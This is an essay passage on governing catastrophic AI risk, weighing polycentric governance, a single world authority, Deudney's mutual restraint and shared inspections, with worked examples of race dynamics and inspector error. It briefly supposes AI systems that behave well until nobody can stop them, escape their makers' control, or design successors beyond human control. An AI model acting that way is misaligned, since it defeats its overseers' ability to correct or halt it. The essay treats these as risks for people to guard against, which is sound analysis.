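Elinor Ostrom's case for many centres of authority relied on trial and error, which requires people to survive their errors. *Governing Complexity* (Kreienkamp and Pegram, 2020), a study of global catastrophic risks that draws on her work, accepts this limit. It argues that small, contained failures help people learn, while one that spreads through the whole system would be catastrophic. Experiments should therefore be safe to fail, meaning that a failure does little harm and cannot spread. This test allows a city to try a congestion charge but rules out releasing an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

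Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that people also learn from near misses. American nuclear operators founded INPO after an accident their industry survived, and AI developers can study models that misbehave in tests or escape without hurting anyone. Learning this way works only if small failures come first, and a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no warning.

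But a world authority would not get a second attempt either. The scientists who misjudged the 1954 bomb worked for a government that fully controlled the project, and they still got the physics wrong. A single authority has the advantage of being able to make everyone stop, but it still has to know when stopping is necessary, and it may know less than the laboratories do.

### When one side could win outright

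Ostrom's villagers also kept their agreements because they expected to meet again, and the same expectation made restraint worthwhile in the repeated herding game. Restraint may no longer be worthwhile if one party can end the relationship in its own favour by cheating.

Suppose each season has a 95% chance of being followed by another. Two herders who keep to the limit earn 10 units each a season, so each can expect 200 in total. Suppose a herder who overgrazes earns 11 this season and may become rich enough to drive the other off the meadow for good. If he succeeds, he earns 20 units in each later season, and if he fails, he earns nothing more. With an even chance of success, he can expect 201 units from overgrazing, slightly more than from restraint.

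A longer future would not restore cooperation, because it increases the prize as well as the loss. Each herder also knows the other can do this calculation, so even a herder who would rather share has a reason to move first. Hobbes based his case for a sovereign on the same distrust.

AI may create this situation if a company or state believes that a decisive lead would let it dominate its rivals permanently. The nuclear powers avoided it because neither expected to destroy all of the other's submarines. Rival AI powers would also be safer if neither could get far ahead unnoticed. This is a good argument for starting inspections while the leading developers are still close in capability.

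If the first superintelligent system is likely to escape its makers' control, developers may also have less reason to race to build it, because the winner would suffer too. But in the Magdeburg experiment, fear of a shared loss led groups to cooperate only when they knew where the threshold was, and AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous their own systems are.

### How a single authority could fail

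Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better alternative, whereas citizens of a badly run country can at least see how other countries are governed.

A related objection is that a single authority makes the same mistake everywhere, while separate ones make different mistakes. This is a good reason for diversity when harm is gradual, but a weaker one when any failure would be final. Suppose that, in the example of the five developers, an inspector has a 10% chance of approving faulty safeguards, which would leave a developer's risk at 2%. The average joint risk is 1.9% a year whether one inspector approves the same safeguards for all five or each developer has its own inspector. A single inspector is occasionally wrong about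 all five developers, while five inspectors will often include at least one who is wrong, and one faulty approval may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Five inspectors would still have an advantage if they compared results, because one inspector's findings might reveal a fault that another had missed. They would have to notice it before the disaster.

Sandberg, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, also has broader doubts about top-down control. In *A safe governance space for humanity*, Fisher and Sandberg (2022) argue that global risks are part of networks in which a small change can spread quickly and unpredictably, and that those who govern are part of the same networks. A government's attempt to restore order can therefore make things worse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some governments' early overconfidence later led people to distrust official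 advice.

They set out five conditions that any system for governing such risks must meet:

1. Officials admit that they can't achieve certainty or full control.
2. They can decide quickly and change course.
3. They monitor the whole network and act on what they learn.
4. People cooperate at every level, from individuals to states.
5. Society prepares in advance for failures that nobody predicted.

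Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing system that meets all five. They find that three of the 14 proposals they assess clearly do, and the most promising is a method for revising policies as conditions change. These are mostly ways of planning, however. They would help a cautious government respond to surprises, but give it no means of dealing with a developer or country that refuses to cooperate.

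Someone also has to create a world authority. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, with punishments that no country could veto. The Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the plan failed. Each side feared being vulnerable to the other during the transition, so the distrust that made an authority desirable also prevented them from creating one.

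An authority could also arise by force. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will would be enough for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation. But if rival powers expect the winner of the AI race to become that superpower, they have even more reason to race.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that some global system capable of settling disputes and ending military competition between great powers is likely to emerge, either as a world state or as a union of states like the EU. They argue that this system would reduce AI risk by removing one reason for an arms race and making common regulation easier. David Thorstad had objected that a world state would not value human survival enormously more than China or the United States already does. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending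 the rivalry between great powers.

Jebari and Adler offer several theories of how this could happen. Trade may make war too expensive, democracies may stop fighting one another, or people may demand a world state that guarantees them equal recognition. These theories contradict each other in places, and none has come true yet. Jebari and Adler also treat the outcomes as about equally able to prevent extinction, but a union that ended war might still fail to stop a company or a small group from causing a catastrophe.

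Timing is the larger problem. Jebari and Adler expect such a system within a few centuries, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt, one of the theorists they discuss, guesses about 200 years. Even if all five developers in the example followed the safeguards throughout, they would have only about a 14% chance of avoiding disaster for 200 years. States and companies will have to manage the most dangerous period without a world authority.

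### Deudney's alternative to a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney seeks an arrangement between anarchy and a world state. As Jebari and Adler summarise his argument, nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to leave states unrestrained, but a world state that held all the weapons would not be the best protection. He proposes that states bind one another by dismantling some weapons, keeping the parts of others separate and slowing down any decision to use them. Nobody could use the remaining weapons unless several separate authorities agreed.

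One of Deudney's historical models is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight each other but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. The arrangement lasted about seventy years and then collapsed over slavery. Vincent Ostrom admired the US Constitution for dividing power. Its history shows that mutual restraint can work on a large scale but can fail when the members disagree about something fundamental.

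An AI version might require American and Chinese inspectors to separately approve any training run above an agreed limit. In the five-developer example, if two independent inspectors must both approve each developer's safeguards, and each misses a fault one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred, and the joint risk falls from 1.9% to 1.1%. Five inspectors who each check a different developer do not provide this protection. Having many centres therefore makes a sudden catastrophe less likely if each can block a dangerous step, but raises the risk if any of them can take that step alone.

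The second approval has drawbacks. Either government could block a harmless model to hold back its rival, and both inspectors could miss the same fault, as happened at Davis-Besse. Shared approval also works only at sites that both governments know about.

### Common rules for a few dangers

Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two approaches. Central oversight of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, would deal with decisive risks, while a network of separate bodies would watch for harms that build up in particular sectors.

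The nuclear model is only partly centralised. An international agency inspects civilian nuclear sites, but governments decide what to do about violations, and five of them can veto action by the UN Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let those five keep their weapons and could not prevent North Korea from leaving and then testing a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has had one. Common rules have therefore achieved a good deal without a world sovereign, though uranium is much easier to track than software.

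The case for common rules is strongest where one failure anywhere could be irreversible and only a few developers can cause it. Kreienkamp and Pegram similarly think fixed rules and clear chains of command work for problems that people can isolate, and they regard nuclear war as less complex than a pandemic because fewer people make the key decisions. AI resembles nuclear war in this respect while only a few companies can build the most dangerous models, but becomes more like a pandemic once those models spread.

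A short list of common rules might forbid publishing the weights of a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic, or letting AI systems design their successors when people cannot stop them. It might also require developers to protect their most capable models from theft and to warn other governments at once if one escapes. Countries could keep trying different laws on fraud, propaganda, job losses and ordinary product safety. For example, if Illinois's audits prove useless, California will have lost little by waiting.

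People would disagree about what belongs on the list. Governments might use it to ban software they merely dislike, while companies would argue that their models fall just outside it. Testers may be unable to say how close a model is to a dangerous ability. Some gradual harms would also have to move onto the list, for example if attackers became able to shut down several power grids at once.

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that could end in devastation. The first power clearly covers spreading a deadly virus, but it doesn't cover building a more capable AI model, because many people welcome that and investors fund it. A rule against building one would need much wider agreement about the danger than exists now, or clear evidence from a near miss.

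Enforcement is the weakest part of the mixed position. Kreienkamp and Pegram observe that nobody at the global level can seriously penalize a powerful state that breaks the rules. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for $31.3 billion to help poorer countries, and by the end of July 2020 it was still $27.9 billion short. The WHO also had no power to make governments share what they knew.

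Countries that agree on AI rules could restrict trade with those that refuse, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did. That could work against a small country that hosts a reckless developer, but the United States and China can both retaliate. Both governments would therefore have to prefer a binding rule on the most dangerous AI to a race, and inspections would have to be good enough that neither had to rely on the other's assurances.
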